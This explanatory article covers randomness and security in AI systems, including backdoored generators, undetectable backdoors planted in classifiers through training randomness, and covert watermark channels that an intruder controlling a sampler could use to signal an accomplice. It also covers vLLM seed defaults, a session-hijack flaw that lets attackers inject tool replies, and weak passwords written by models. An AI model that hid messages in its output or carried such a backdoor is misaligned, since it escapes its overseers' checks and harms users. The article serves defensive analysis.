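In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, described two prisoners who may write to each other only if the warden can read every message. The warden lets them add an authentication code, a short string that shows nobody has altered the text. Simmons found that they can hide a second message in their choice of code, and he called this a subliminal channel. His paper *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows that if the code gives r bits of protection against forgery,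 hiding ℓ bits leaves r − ℓ. With a 20-bit code, hiding 10 bits raises a forger's chance of success from about one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the visible message stays the same. Detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind the code.

The idea came from arms control. The United States considered secretly moving missiles among a larger number of silos, with devices reporting to the Soviet Union how many silos were occupied. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons realised that a suitably built Soviet module could hide a missile's location in the American answers. The NSA accepted the theory but thought the leak would be easy to prevent in practice.

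Random choices make covert channels easy to build. Suppose a device attaches a fresh random number to each message and holds a secret key that maps each number to a bit, which is unpredictable without the key. To leak a 1, the device draws numbers until one maps to 1, which takes two draws on average, and sends that number. Anyone with the key learns one bit per message, while everyone else sees ordinary random numbers. A component with only one correct output can't hide bits this way, because a checker could detect any deviation.

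This scheme has a weakness for the saboteur, because anyone who takes the device apart finds the key and can use the leak too. Young and Yung fixed this weakness in 1996 by putting only a public encryption key in the device. The manufacturer keeps the private key, so an engineer who discovers the mechanism still cannot read what it leaks, which is the distinctive feature of kleptography.

*Cliptography* (Russell, Tang and colleagues, 2015) notes that crippling attacks remain possible even when a sabotaged system's output is indistinguishable from that of a secure reference version. It also cites a 2014 result by Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway that extends such attacks to randomized encryption in general. A language model's sampler also makes random choices, except at temperature zero, so it gives an attacker the same kind of freedom.

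### The definition of a backdoored generator

Umesh and Vijay Vazirani had described generators with a trapdoor in 1983, as a useful part for other protocols. Three decades later, after the Snowden documents, Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, defined the malicious version. It consists of three algorithms:

- K, which the saboteur runs once, produces a public key pk and a secret key sk.
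- G, the generator itself, takes pk and the current state and produces an output and the next state.
- A, the attack, takes sk and some of the outputs.

In Dual EC, pk is the pair of points P and Q, and sk is the number d.

The definition requires that, without sk, no program that runs for at most t steps and sees q outputs can tell them from random bits with an advantage above δ. With sk, the attack must succeed at a stated task to a degree of at least ε. The easiest task is to tell the output from random bits. A harder one is to recover the current state, which gives every later output. A third is to compute any earlier or later output from any single output. In all three, the generator starts from a random state that the saboteur doesn't know.

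By this measure, Dual EC was imperfect sabotage. The attack always succeeds (ε = 1), but the bias in the output gives an outsider an advantage of about 1/100 in roughly 65,000 steps. Dodis and colleagues show how a saboteur could avoid the bias. At each step, the generator uses its state to create a fresh key and encrypt that key under pk. It outputs the encrypted key and keeps the key itself as its next state, so the saboteur can recover that state by decrypting one output. If the encryption scheme's ciphertexts look like random bits, so does the generator's output.

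A backdoored generator can also be used to build public-key encryption. To send a secret bit, the sender transmits the generator's output for a 1 and truly random bits for a 0, and only the holder of sk can tell which is which. Backdoored generators therefore exist if and only if public-key encryption with random-looking ciphertexts exists. Dodis and colleagues offer this as a reason why nobody has reported a deployed backdoored generator built only from ordinary ciphers and hash functions. A saboteur could hide a shared secret in such a generator, but anyone who read the code could use that secret.

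The definition covers the generators that produce an agent's keys and login tokens. It is less clear whether it covers the generator used to sample a model's text, because the attack is given the generator's raw outputs. The theorem doesn't show whether someone with the secret key sk could recover the generator's state from the text alone.

### Repairing the output

A user who must keep a suspect generator, perhaps because a standard requires it, might hash its output to try to destroy the structure an attacker needs. Dodis and colleagues prove that this defense fails if the saboteur knew the hash function when designing the generator.

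In their counterexample, the generator encrypts part of its own state under the saboteur's public key, pk. For each bit of the ciphertext, it draws candidate outputs until the hash of one begins with that bit, then releases that candidate. The ciphertext looks random, so the hashed outputs do too. After about one output per ciphertext bit, the saboteur can read the ciphertext from the first bits of the hashed outputs, decrypt it and predict the remaining outputs. Neither using an ideal hash function nor discarding most of each output prevents this.

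A salt, a random value added to the input of the hash, defeats this attack if the designer could not know it. Without the salt, the generator cannot compute its candidates' hashes to test them. Dodis and colleagues prove that the repaired output then looks random even to an attacker who has sk and later learns the salt. So the salt can be public, as long as someone picks it after the design is fixed and keeps it away from the generator.

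The proof covers an attacker who knows everything except the starting state. If two runs from fresh random states often gave the same output, anyone could expose the generator by running a second copy and comparing outputs, so repeats must be rare. This means that even someone with sk can rarely guess a particular output. For n-bit outputs, the chance of a correct guess is at most √(δ + 2⁻ⁿ). To an attacker without the raw output, the salted hash is an unpredictable number.

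That bound is too loose to be reassuring about Dual EC. When δ is 1/100, it allows a guess to succeed about 10% of the time, and an attacker can make many guesses. Salting would probably still work with Dual EC, because its outputs rarely repeat, but the general theorem doesn't prove it.

The type of processing matters as much as the salt. If the user scrambles the output reversibly, an attacker who learns the scrambling key can simply undo it. Adding a secret mask to every output (by XOR, which flips the bits where the mask has a 1) fails even if the attacker never learns the mask. Combining two masked outputs by XOR cancels it:

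(r₁ ⊕ m) ⊕ (r₂ ⊕ m) = r₁ ⊕ r₂

A generator can hide its leak in that difference. A pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose results look random to anyone without the key, does work if the key stays secret. But as Dodis and colleagues point out, a user who has a trustworthy one could generate the random numbers with it and discard the suspect generator.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) gives a stronger negative result. It constructs output that looks random but remains recognisable to a key holder after certain kinds of damage, such as random changes to some of the bits. If the user's attempt to clean the output amounts to such damage, the key holder can still recognise a single output, even if the user's own randomness stays secret. Recognising an output is a weaker ability than predicting the next one, but the result shows that light processing is not a general fix.

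*Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) proposes a remedy that uses certified randomness. A quantum device answers challenges, and a checker confirms that the answers contain fresh randomness. The suspect generator would supply only the challenges. The guarantee depends on the device having no information about the generator's back door, so it would fail if one party had sabotaged both the generator and the device.

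The salt is the useful result for an operator of agents, but the theorem covers only generators that start from an honest state and follow their published code. A sealed chip that ignores its seed and emits a sequence its maker has stored meets neither condition. Once the maker learned the salt, it could hash the stored sequence and get the same numbers as the user.

### Why no statistical test can certify a generator

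A statistical test is a program that reads a generator's output and accepts or rejects it. If a feasible test accepted truly random bits 99% of the time but a backdoored generator's output only 90% of the time, it would have an advantage of nine percentage points without the secret key. This cannot happen under the definition if δ is tiny, so every feasible test must accept the backdoored generator's output almost exactly as often as it accepts truly random bits. This holds for any feasible amount of output.

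A much simpler attack is to seed a sound generator at random and keep a copy of the seed. The numbers have the same distribution as an honest user's, so no amount of computing on the numbers alone could reveal that the copy exists.

Tests remain useful for rejecting a generator because they catch stuck bits, short cycles and biases such as the one in Dual EC. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) includes an experiment in which a sabotaged generator passed NIST's test suite.

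A proof about a generator's code can go further than black-box tests, which cannot detect some backdoored generators (*Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG*, 2017). That paper gives a computer-checked proof that the generator in mbedTLS, a widely used cryptographic library, follows its specification and that its output is pseudorandom. The proof assumes that the seed is random and secret and that the hash-based function inside the generator is sound.

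Nobody has proved the second assumption for any function. Secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Confidence in real generators comes instead from long public efforts to break them. Most of the theorems also describe only what happens as keys grow, so getting a figure for a particular key length takes further calculation.

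The attacker's secret, like the user's, depends on unproved assumptions for its protection. A backdoored generator in the sense of Dodis and colleagues needs public-key encryption, which may be a stronger assumption than one-way functions. If one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not, users could have secure generators without the risk of these back doors, though few cryptographers expect that.

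### Backdoors planted through training randomness

Training a model also uses random numbers, for example to set its initial weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines what a dishonest training company could do with these numbers. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to reverse any decision by slightly altering the application, without the bank finding out.

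Their theorem concerns a method called Random Fourier Features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. For an application x, written as a list of d numbers, the network computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The training program draws each list gᵢ from a bell-shaped distribution, along with a random shift bᵢ, and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ. A positive total might mean approval and a negative one rejection.

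The dishonest company follows this program exactly, on the bank's own data, except that it draws the lists gᵢ from a different distribution. The lists look bell-shaped in every direction that an outsider can feasibly examine, but their values bunch at regular intervals along one secret direction. This lets the company construct a key k for which every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total therefore changes sign, which reverses the decision.

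Finding the bunching without the key is the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. It is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of the newest public-key encryption. If those problems are hard, no efficient program can tell the backdoored network from an honest one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the company used. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero), relies instead on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis.

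The change to the application can be small. If the classifier takes d inputs, the size of the change is about d^ε for any chosen ε above zero, compared with about √d for the changes that naturally mislead classifiers. With 10,000 inputs and ε = 1/4, these sizes are 10 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

Checking the computation is not enough, because the company could prove to the bank that it ran the right program on the right data and the backdoor would still be there. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank supply the random numbers, that the company prove it drew them properly, or that they be generated jointly by several servers, at least one of which is honest. These measures suit a customer who is buying only computing power, but they are much harder to apply when the company also designs the training method.

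A language model differs greatly from the networks in the theorem. It has many layers, and training changes its initial weights over a huge number of steps, whereas the vulnerable lists gᵢ stay fixed. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They do prove that any network can be rebuilt so that further training leaves it unchanged, but an attacker would have to alter the network itself, which takes more than control of the random numbers. The backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. The nearest match in an agent system would be a small classifier, built on random features, that screens the agent's actions.

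Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real and likely widespread". Their proof that a backdoor can exist supports "real" but not "likely widespread", because neither the proof nor the theorems on generators show how often anyone has planted one.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a limit on a more familiar attack, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data so that a secret pattern in the input triggers bad behaviour. If the pattern enters training only through the labels on those examples, the model learns it from them, and a defender with full access to the model and an equal number of correctly labelled examples can learn it the same way. In tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and defender both succeeded when the pattern was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically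 hard.

The result doesn't cover tampering with the training randomness or direct edits to the weights, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues. It does cover random token sampling. Kaneko argues that a defender who controls the inference environment can reproduce any random numbers the trigger relies on. A customer who sees only the text can't do this, and even the defender first needs examples of the trigger.

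### Watermarks that outsiders cannot detect

The theorem closest to a deployed language model comes from *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023), which replaces the sampler's random numbers for a benign purpose. The aim was to let a model's owner recognise its text without changing the text's quality. A watermark is a statistical pattern that only a key holder can detect. Earlier schemes raised the probability of some words above what the model assigned, which a user could in principle notice.

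The scheme writes each token as a string of binary digits, about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000. For each digit, the model gives a probability p that it is 1. The sampler writes a 1 if a number u between 0 and 1 is at most p, as in inverse transform sampling, but it computes u from a secret key with a pseudorandom function instead of drawing it at random. These values look like ordinary random draws to anyone without the key, so the digits have the probabilities the model gave.

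The key holder can later recompute every u and compare it with the text. Each digit gets the score

ln(1/u) if it is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0

If u was 0.2 and the model gave both digits equal probability, the sampler wrote a 1, which scores 1.61. A 0 would have scored 0.22. Text unrelated to the key averages 1 per digit. Watermarked text averages 1 + H ln 2, where H is the entropy of the model's choice in bits, so the average is 1.69 when both digits are equally likely. The detector can compute the score without the prompt or the model's probabilities. The total excess over unrelated text grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows only with its square root, so the watermark is easier to detect in longer passages.

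If the sampler used the same values of u for every answer, repeated requests would produce suspiciously similar text and reveal the scheme. Christ and colleagues therefore begin each answer with truly random draws. Once these draws have enough entropy to make the opening effectively unique, the sampler feeds the opening and each position into the keyed function. The detector tries every possible opening.

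The watermark is provably undetectable. An outsider may send any feasible number of prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Their chance of telling the watermarked model from the original is still only negligibly better than guessing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, and it holds for every language model.

It also has firm limits. Christ and colleagues show that an outsider with unlimited computing power could find the watermark by trying every key, so the survey *SoK* (2024) defines undetectability only against efficient observers. An answer with little entropy cannot carry an undetectable watermark, because an outsider could ask the same question many times and count the answers. This rules out undetectable watermarks in many of an agent's short, predictable outputs, such as a yes or no, or a standard command.

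A user can also remove the watermark by requesting the text one token at a time, so that every token comes from the truly random opening. Christ and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $960 for 8,000 tokens at 2023 prices for OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with $0.48 for an ordinary request. Paraphrasing is cheaper. Golowich and Moitra (2024) designed undetectable watermarks to withstand changes to a constant fraction of the text, and *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) adds protection against forged marks. Practical systems don't necessarily have these guarantees. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) tested one scheme on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters but proved undetectability for a different one.

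An intruder who controls the sampler could use the same keyed function to mark an agent's text for an accomplice, and users could not detect the mark by studying the text. A watermark conveys only that it is present. Rinberg and colleagues note that repeated watermarking can carry a longer message, though even the best such schemes carry only about one bit per block of text with roughly 128 bits of entropy. Methods that assume nobody will edit the text carry far more.

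Under the theorem, the intruder is safe only from people who don't know which random numbers the sampler should have used. If a trusted log records the seed, a verifier can recompute the draws, and those of a sampler that has switched to its own keyed function won't match. The intruder must then hide the message in the few places where rounding differences make two tokens acceptable. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this happens at about 2% of tokens. With two options at each, the intruder can send little more than 0.02 bits per token, compared with up to 1.3 in the earlier file report example.

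That figure comes from a simplified model and requires the seed to be longer than the answer, which means about 8,600 bits for 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. It also assumes that the receiver does not know the seed and the intruder did not choose it. An intruder who can pick the seed may search for one whose honest output contains the message, and the verifier's recomputation would then match.

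## What surveys and advisories show about AI software

Most published evidence about random numbers in AI software concerns defaults, meaning the generator and seed that a program uses unless someone chooses others. Researchers have surveyed these defaults in machine learning libraries, and security advisories describe a few cases in which a predictable value created a vulnerability. Several experiments from 2026 also measured what happens when people ask a language model for a random value instead of using a generator.

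### Generators and seeds in machine learning libraries

Prabhu and colleagues published the broadest survey, which covers 13 packages, in February 2026. Seven are general tools for building and training models, and six add privacy protection or support federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. None is an inference server such as vLLM, so the survey describes the layer underneath the software that runs an agent.

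| Package | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the processor, Philox on the GPU | Operating system (clock on some Windows systems) |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user must supply one |
| TF.Keras | TensorFlow's | Random number from 1 to 10⁹ |
| Keras | That of the framework beneath it | The string "global_seed" |
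| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |
| scikit-learn | NumPy's | NumPy's |
| Opacus | PyTorch's | PyTorch's |
| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's | Clock, for noise added centrally |
| Diffprivlib | NumPy's or the operating system's | Operating system |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's | None; the user must supply one |
| FedML-AI | PyTorch's | PyTorch's |
| TensorFlow Federated | TensorFlow's | Clock |

PyTorch matters most for agents because vLLM and the Hugging Face library run on it. Its GPU generator, Philox, computes each number directly from the seed and a counter, so thousands of GPU threads can produce different parts of the sequence in parallel. Neither Philox nor the Mersenne Twister is cryptographically secure. The default seed is usually sound, though, because PyTorch gets it from the operating system's secure generator, except on Windows, where it uses the clock. The survey's text limits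 this exception to 32-bit Windows, but its summary table does not.

Some of the other default seeds are easier to guess. TF.Keras, the version of Keras tied to TensorFlow, picks its seed from a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. JAX requires the user to supply a seed, which helps researchers repeat experiments but leaves security to users who may know little about it. The entry for Keras is a string, which is puzzling because the generators beneath it take whole numbers as seeds. The string may only be the label under which Keras stores the seed.

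A guessable seed probably does the most damage in the six privacy and federated learning packages, where random noise provides the protection. Only two, Opacus and Diffprivlib, offer a cryptographically secure generator. Opacus leaves it off by default because it is slower. The add-on that supplies it has not been updated since 2021 and does not work with newer versions of PyTorch without modification. TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy offer no secure generator and do not warn the user.

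TensorFlow Federated is the survey's most concrete example. Its server repeatedly combines updates from many devices and adds noise to the total so that nobody can recover one participant's data. The seed for the noise comes from the server's clock and increases predictably each round. If a participant can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window, and the clock counts microseconds, there are ten million possible seeds. That is about 23 bits, fewer than the 32 that protected the emptied bitcoin wallets. Anyone who finds the right seed can subtract the noise. Prabhu and colleagues present this as a worked example and report no attack on a running system. They told developers about the vulnerabilities before publishing.

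The packages' own tests would not catch such a problem. Most check that the same seed gives the same numbers, or that the results fall in the expected range. TensorFlow applies a statistical test to two distributions, but only when used through Keras, and JAX Privacy tests one distribution. PyTorch's statistical test covers a module that no machine learning function uses. As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of the 13 packages tests its generator with a standard battery such as NIST's.

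An audit of the privacy guarantees can miss a weak generator too. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of these guarantees, on Opacus ten times at each of six privacy settings. With a known rounding problem repaired, it reported violations in 36 of 60 runs with the secure generator and 32 of 60 with the insecure one, so its results did not distinguish the two generators. Their own remedy, RNGGuard, replaces insecure calls while a program runs.

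### vLLM's default seed

PyTorch's sound default does not protect programs built on it that set the seed themselves, as vLLM does. According to the current edition of vLLM's *Reproducibility* documentation page, the V1 engine has a default seed of 0. An operator can pick another number but cannot leave the seed unset. An earlier edition also describes the previous engine, V0, which set no seed and gave different results on each run.

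The stated reason is that parallel workers must produce the same tokens. A large model often runs on several GPUs, with a separate worker process for each. WoosukKwon (2025), a vLLM developer, explained in the proposal for the change that workers without a common seed were sampling different tokens. This was harmless at first because vLLM used the first worker's token and discarded the rest. It became a problem with speculative decoding, in which a method that needs less compute drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. If the workers end up with different tokens, they can't continue from the same text.

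Any shared seed would have solved this, including a fresh secret one sent to the workers at start-up. A constant is simpler and makes debugging easier.

With seed 0, the server's starting state is known. WoosukKwon noted that the first few outputs could now match from one run to the next. Someone who knew the model, software version, hardware and settings might therefore reproduce a newly started server's first answer to a known prompt.

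Prediction is harder once many people are using the server. A request without its own seed takes numbers from a sequence it shares with other requests, and which numbers it gets depends on how much text the server has already produced and what else is in the batch. The batch also changes the rounding. But the sequence itself is not secret, so an outsider lacks only the current position in it, which depends on traffic and was not designed to be secret. That position is probably hard to guess on a busy public service, but it would be much easier to guess on a server that one team restarts every morning and rarely uses. An outsider can usually compute the model's probabilities, because vLLM mostly serves open models.

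The seed setting applies to Python's *random* module and NumPy as well as PyTorch, so it can also affect code outside the model. vLLM's workers normally run in separate processes, so the setting doesn't affect the generators of the application that started them. An operator can turn this separation off, which vLLM lists as one way to get repeatable results in offline use. The application's generators then start from seed 0 too. If the application made session identifiers with Python's *random* module, the same identifiers could come back after every restart. Identifiers from the operating system's generator would be unaffected.

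### Batch invariance

vLLM's earlier documentation said that an online server could not give repeatable results, because the order in which requests arrive is almost impossible to fix. *Batch Invariance* describes a mode in the current version that makes them possible by using routines whose results do not depend on the size of the batch or the order of the requests in it. The mode is in beta and off by default. It runs on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and the project has tested it on about two dozen families and versions of models. It may slow the server because it disables several optimisations.

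The example in the documentation sets a seed of 42 on the request itself. The per-request seed presumably matters because batch-invariant arithmetic fixes the model's probabilities but would not by itself give a request the same place in a shared random sequence. With both settings, the output no longer depends on other users' requests, so anyone who knows the seed, the prompt and the model can recompute it, and a seed copied from the documentation is easy to guess.

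Even then, the guarantee holds only for the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant routines do not remove differences caused by the number of GPUs sharing a model. To reproduce a server's output exactly, an outsider would therefore need to know how its operator divided the model across GPUs, or try the likely arrangements.

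### Seed settings in commercial interfaces

Of the main commercial interfaces in 2025, OpenAI's and Google's Gemini accepted an optional seed with each request, but Anthropic's had no seed setting. OpenAI and Google promised only a best effort at repeating an output. Google stated that its service would pick a random seed if the caller gave none.

Such a setting covers only the caller's own requests and doesn't reveal the seeds that other customers get. A predictor also needs the model's probabilities, which the interfaces limit. In tests that the security company Irregular describes in *Vibe Password Generation*, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each step for GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's returned none for Claude. Without exact repeatability, a customer trying to recompute an output faces much the same difficulty as an attacker trying to predict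 it.

### A predictable hash in vLLM's cache

Software can depend on a value being unpredictable even if it never calls a random number generator. vLLM had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-25183, in its prefix cache.

Many requests to a language model begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions. The server saves its intermediate results for that opening and reuses them when another request starts the same way. To find them quickly, it looks up a hash of the opening's tokens. Two different openings can occasionally have the same hash (a collision), and the server may then continue one user's request from results computed for different text.

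vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but makes no attempt to resist deliberate collisions. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the hash that Python gives to *None*, its marker for an empty value, became a predictable constant in version 3.12. Before that, it had usually varied from run to run because it came from a memory address. The hash of a prompt's first block of tokens included this value, so the variation had been protecting the cache by accident. Python's developers removed it to make programs more reproducible.

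An attacker who knew a prompt in use could then look for a different prompt with the same hash and send it first, causing the other user's request to reuse the wrong saved results. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, gives the flaw a severity of 2.6 out of 10. The attack is rated as difficult and as requiring both some access to the service and an action by another user, with a small effect on the integrity of the output and none on confidentiality. vLLM fixed the flaw in version 0.7.2 in February 2025 by starting the hashes from a value that changes on every run.

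The low score seems right for a chatbot. It is less informative about the risk from an agent, because it measures the flaw in the server and not what the operator has connected to the server. An agent might act on the corrupted answer before anyone reads it.

### Predictable session identifiers

Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server can give each connection a session identifier, which it uses to match requests with replies.

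In October 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6515, a flaw in oatpp-mcp, a C++ implementation of the Model Context Protocol. The software used the memory address of each session object as the session's identifier. Programs reuse memory, so the addresses recur, and an attacker with access to the server could guess an identifier that a later user would receive. The attacker could then inject replies into that user's session, and the user's agent would treat them as coming from the tool.

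The fault was in this implementation, not in the protocol. The protocol's 2025 security guidance requires unpredictable session identifiers and forbids servers from using them to authenticate callers. This kind of mistake is also old. MITRE's *CWE-335*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers random number generators with badly managed seeds. Its recorded cases include a product that never seeded the generator for its session identifiers and a cloud application whose passwords depended on when it was deployed.

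### Passwords written by a model

The failures described so far came from code, but a language model can also write a "random" value directly as text. In the main study of this, from early 2026, Irregular sent "Please generate a password" 50 times each to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, using a new conversation each time. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Fifty requests to Claude produced only 30 different passwords, and one of these came up 18 times. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with v, and almost half of Gemini's began with K or k. Claude's passwords still looked strong because they were usually about 16 characters long and mixed letters, digits and symbols, and the password manager KeePass rated one at around 100 bits. A strength meter scores one password at a time, so it cannot detect that the same model gives the same password to other people.

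Irregular estimated the passwords' entropy in two ways. For Claude, it counted how often each character appeared at each position. A random choice among 70 characters has 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random 16-character password has about 98 bits. Claude's passwords had 2.08 bits in the first character and about 27 in total. For GPT-5.2, Irregular used the probabilities that OpenAI's interface reported while the model wrote one 20-character password. Most characters had less than one bit, and the model gave the fifteenth a probability of 99.7%. The password had about 20 bits in total, compared with over 120 for a random password of that length.

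Even 27 bits probably overstates the strength of Claude's passwords. That estimate adds up the entropy at each position as if the characters were independent, but in these passwords one character largely determines the next. It is also an average, and a single guess at the most common password would have been right 36% of the time in this sample, which is equivalent to about 1.5 bits. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong attempts, which would stop an attacker from trying a million passwords but not from trying this one. The 36% comes from one request at a temperature of 0.7, and a differently worded request might produce a different most common password.

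The habit matters more in agents than in chatbots because the user may never see the password. Irregular found coding agents that made up a password while setting up a database, although they could have run a proper generator with one command. Small changes in wording affected the choice. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 typically ran a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote one itself when asked to "suggest" one. Some agents used a secure generator when asked for a "secure" database server, but sometimes didn't when the request left out that word. Irregular reported these as examples and gave no rates.

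Some evidence suggests that passwords written by language models are in use. GitGuardian, a company that sells scanning for leaked passwords and keys, trained simple statistical classifiers to recognise them. The training sample was 8,000 passwords from 40 models, according to daily.dev. The classifiers identified the right model in 55% of cases and the right provider in 65%. GitGuardian then applied them to 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. NHIMG reports that they flagged 28,000 as probably written by a model.

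That is only 0.08% of the total, so the count is sensitive to errors. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one ordinary password in 2,000, mistakes would account for about 17,000 of the 28,000. The collection also contains only passwords that people had exposed in public code, and many of these may have been for testing. It is evidence that model-written passwords get into software, but little evidence of how many protect anything.

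### Random numbers and coin flips

The same unevenness appears with plain numbers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for samples from 15 standard probability distributions. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 numbers in a single answer and another 1,000 through separate requests, in which the model could not see its other answers. They then tested whether the numbers fitted the distribution.

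Ten of the 11 models failed on all 15 distributions when each number was requested separately, and the eleventh passed on one. The models did somewhat better when they wrote all the numbers in a single answer, with the best model passing on six distributions and the median model on one. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical distance from the correct distribution was about 0.01 in a single answer and 0.15 with separate requests. A model that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25 on this measure.

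Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction, since a model that can see its earlier numbers can choose values it has underused. This makes the frequencies more even but doesn't protect against an adversary. A source that avoids recent values makes its next value easier to guess, so it fails the next-bit test even if every value appears equally often in the end.

The same bias appeared in a practical task. Six models each wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with instructions to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put 46.8% of them at B. GPT-OSS-120B put 4.5% at A and 54.6% at C, so a student could score 54.6% on its questions by always answering C.

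Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to simulate a fair coin 50 times in each of four languages, at temperature 1 and without writing out any reasoning. GPT 5.1 gave heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, the latter well within chance for 50 flips. In French and Spanish, it gave one side at least 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured one side at least 90% of the time in every language. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split evenly in Spanish but gave the same side every time in Chinese. An operator who tested a model's coin flips in one language would therefore learn little about its flips in another.

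When this study asked models for random four-digit PINs, most scored above 0.87 on an index where 1 means perfectly even, and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 0.99. These scores should not reassure anyone, because the researchers drew only 50 PINs and there are 10,000 possible ones. A model that picked evenly from only 200 PINs would still produce about 44 different ones in 50 draws, and an attacker would have 200 to try instead of 10,000. The scores also don't fit the formula in the paper, which gives at most about 0.42 for 50 draws even if all of them differ, so Zheng and colleagues must have scaled this item differently.

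Both experiments tested the models without tools, and the coin study also did not let them reason before answering. Current models that reason first or can run code may do better. The results describe the model itself as a source of randomness, which is what a user gets whenever an agent treats a request as too simple to need a tool.

### Why a sound sampler does not help

All of these failures can happen even when the sampler works correctly. If the model gives its most likely password a probability of 36%, a sampler with a secret, high-entropy seed will still produce that password 36% of the time. Even if the random number u that selects a character is impossible to predict, almost every value of u selects the same character when that character covers 99.7% of the interval from 0 to 1.

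The probabilities are uneven because training rewards a model for predicting the next token. A good prediction puts most of the probability on a few tokens, whereas a good password requires every permitted character to be equally likely. Vesselin Bontchev, a reader of Schneier on Security's *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), made a similar point: "Programs designed to generate statistically likely words happen to generate statistically likely passwords." *The Randomness Floor* (2026) measured token probabilities directly across 31,200 generations from seven models in five languages. The probabilities differed significantly from uniform in every condition, even when the prompt had no meaningful content.

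Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but not enough to make the characters unpredictable. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces the ratio between two probabilities with its square root. If one character has a probability of 99.7% and its only alternative has 0.3%, the ratio falls from 332:1 to about 18:1, and the first character still appears 95% of the time. Commercial services cap the setting, and Claude's maximum was 1.0. At that maximum, Irregular got the most common password twice in ten tries. A much higher temperature would also flatten the probabilities that keep the model writing a password at all.

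An attacker also needs much less here than in the cases above. Anyone can send the same request to the same model many times and list the common answers, without finding a seed or breaking into a server.

Correcting a model's bias does not make it a secure source of randomness. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models (2026)* proposes a way to make models follow a stated distribution more closely, but cautions that the method is not a cryptographically secure generator. Evenly distributed outputs are enough for a fair quiz or a simulation, but a cryptographic key must also be unknown to everyone else.

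### Calling a system generator

An agent with access to a command line can avoid the problem by getting the random value from the operating system. The model's biases then have no effect on the result because the model does not choose the characters. Sixteen characters drawn uniformly from a set of 70 have the full 98 bits of entropy, regardless of which model made the call.

It matters which generator the agent calls. Zhao and colleagues note that the usual workaround for a model's poor sampling is to have it write code using a library such as NumPy. This works for statistics, but NumPy's generators are not cryptographically secure, and if the model adds a fixed seed by default, the output would be completely predictable. Passwords and keys need the operating system's secure generator, and even that generator can repeat its output on a virtual machine resumed from a copied snapshot.

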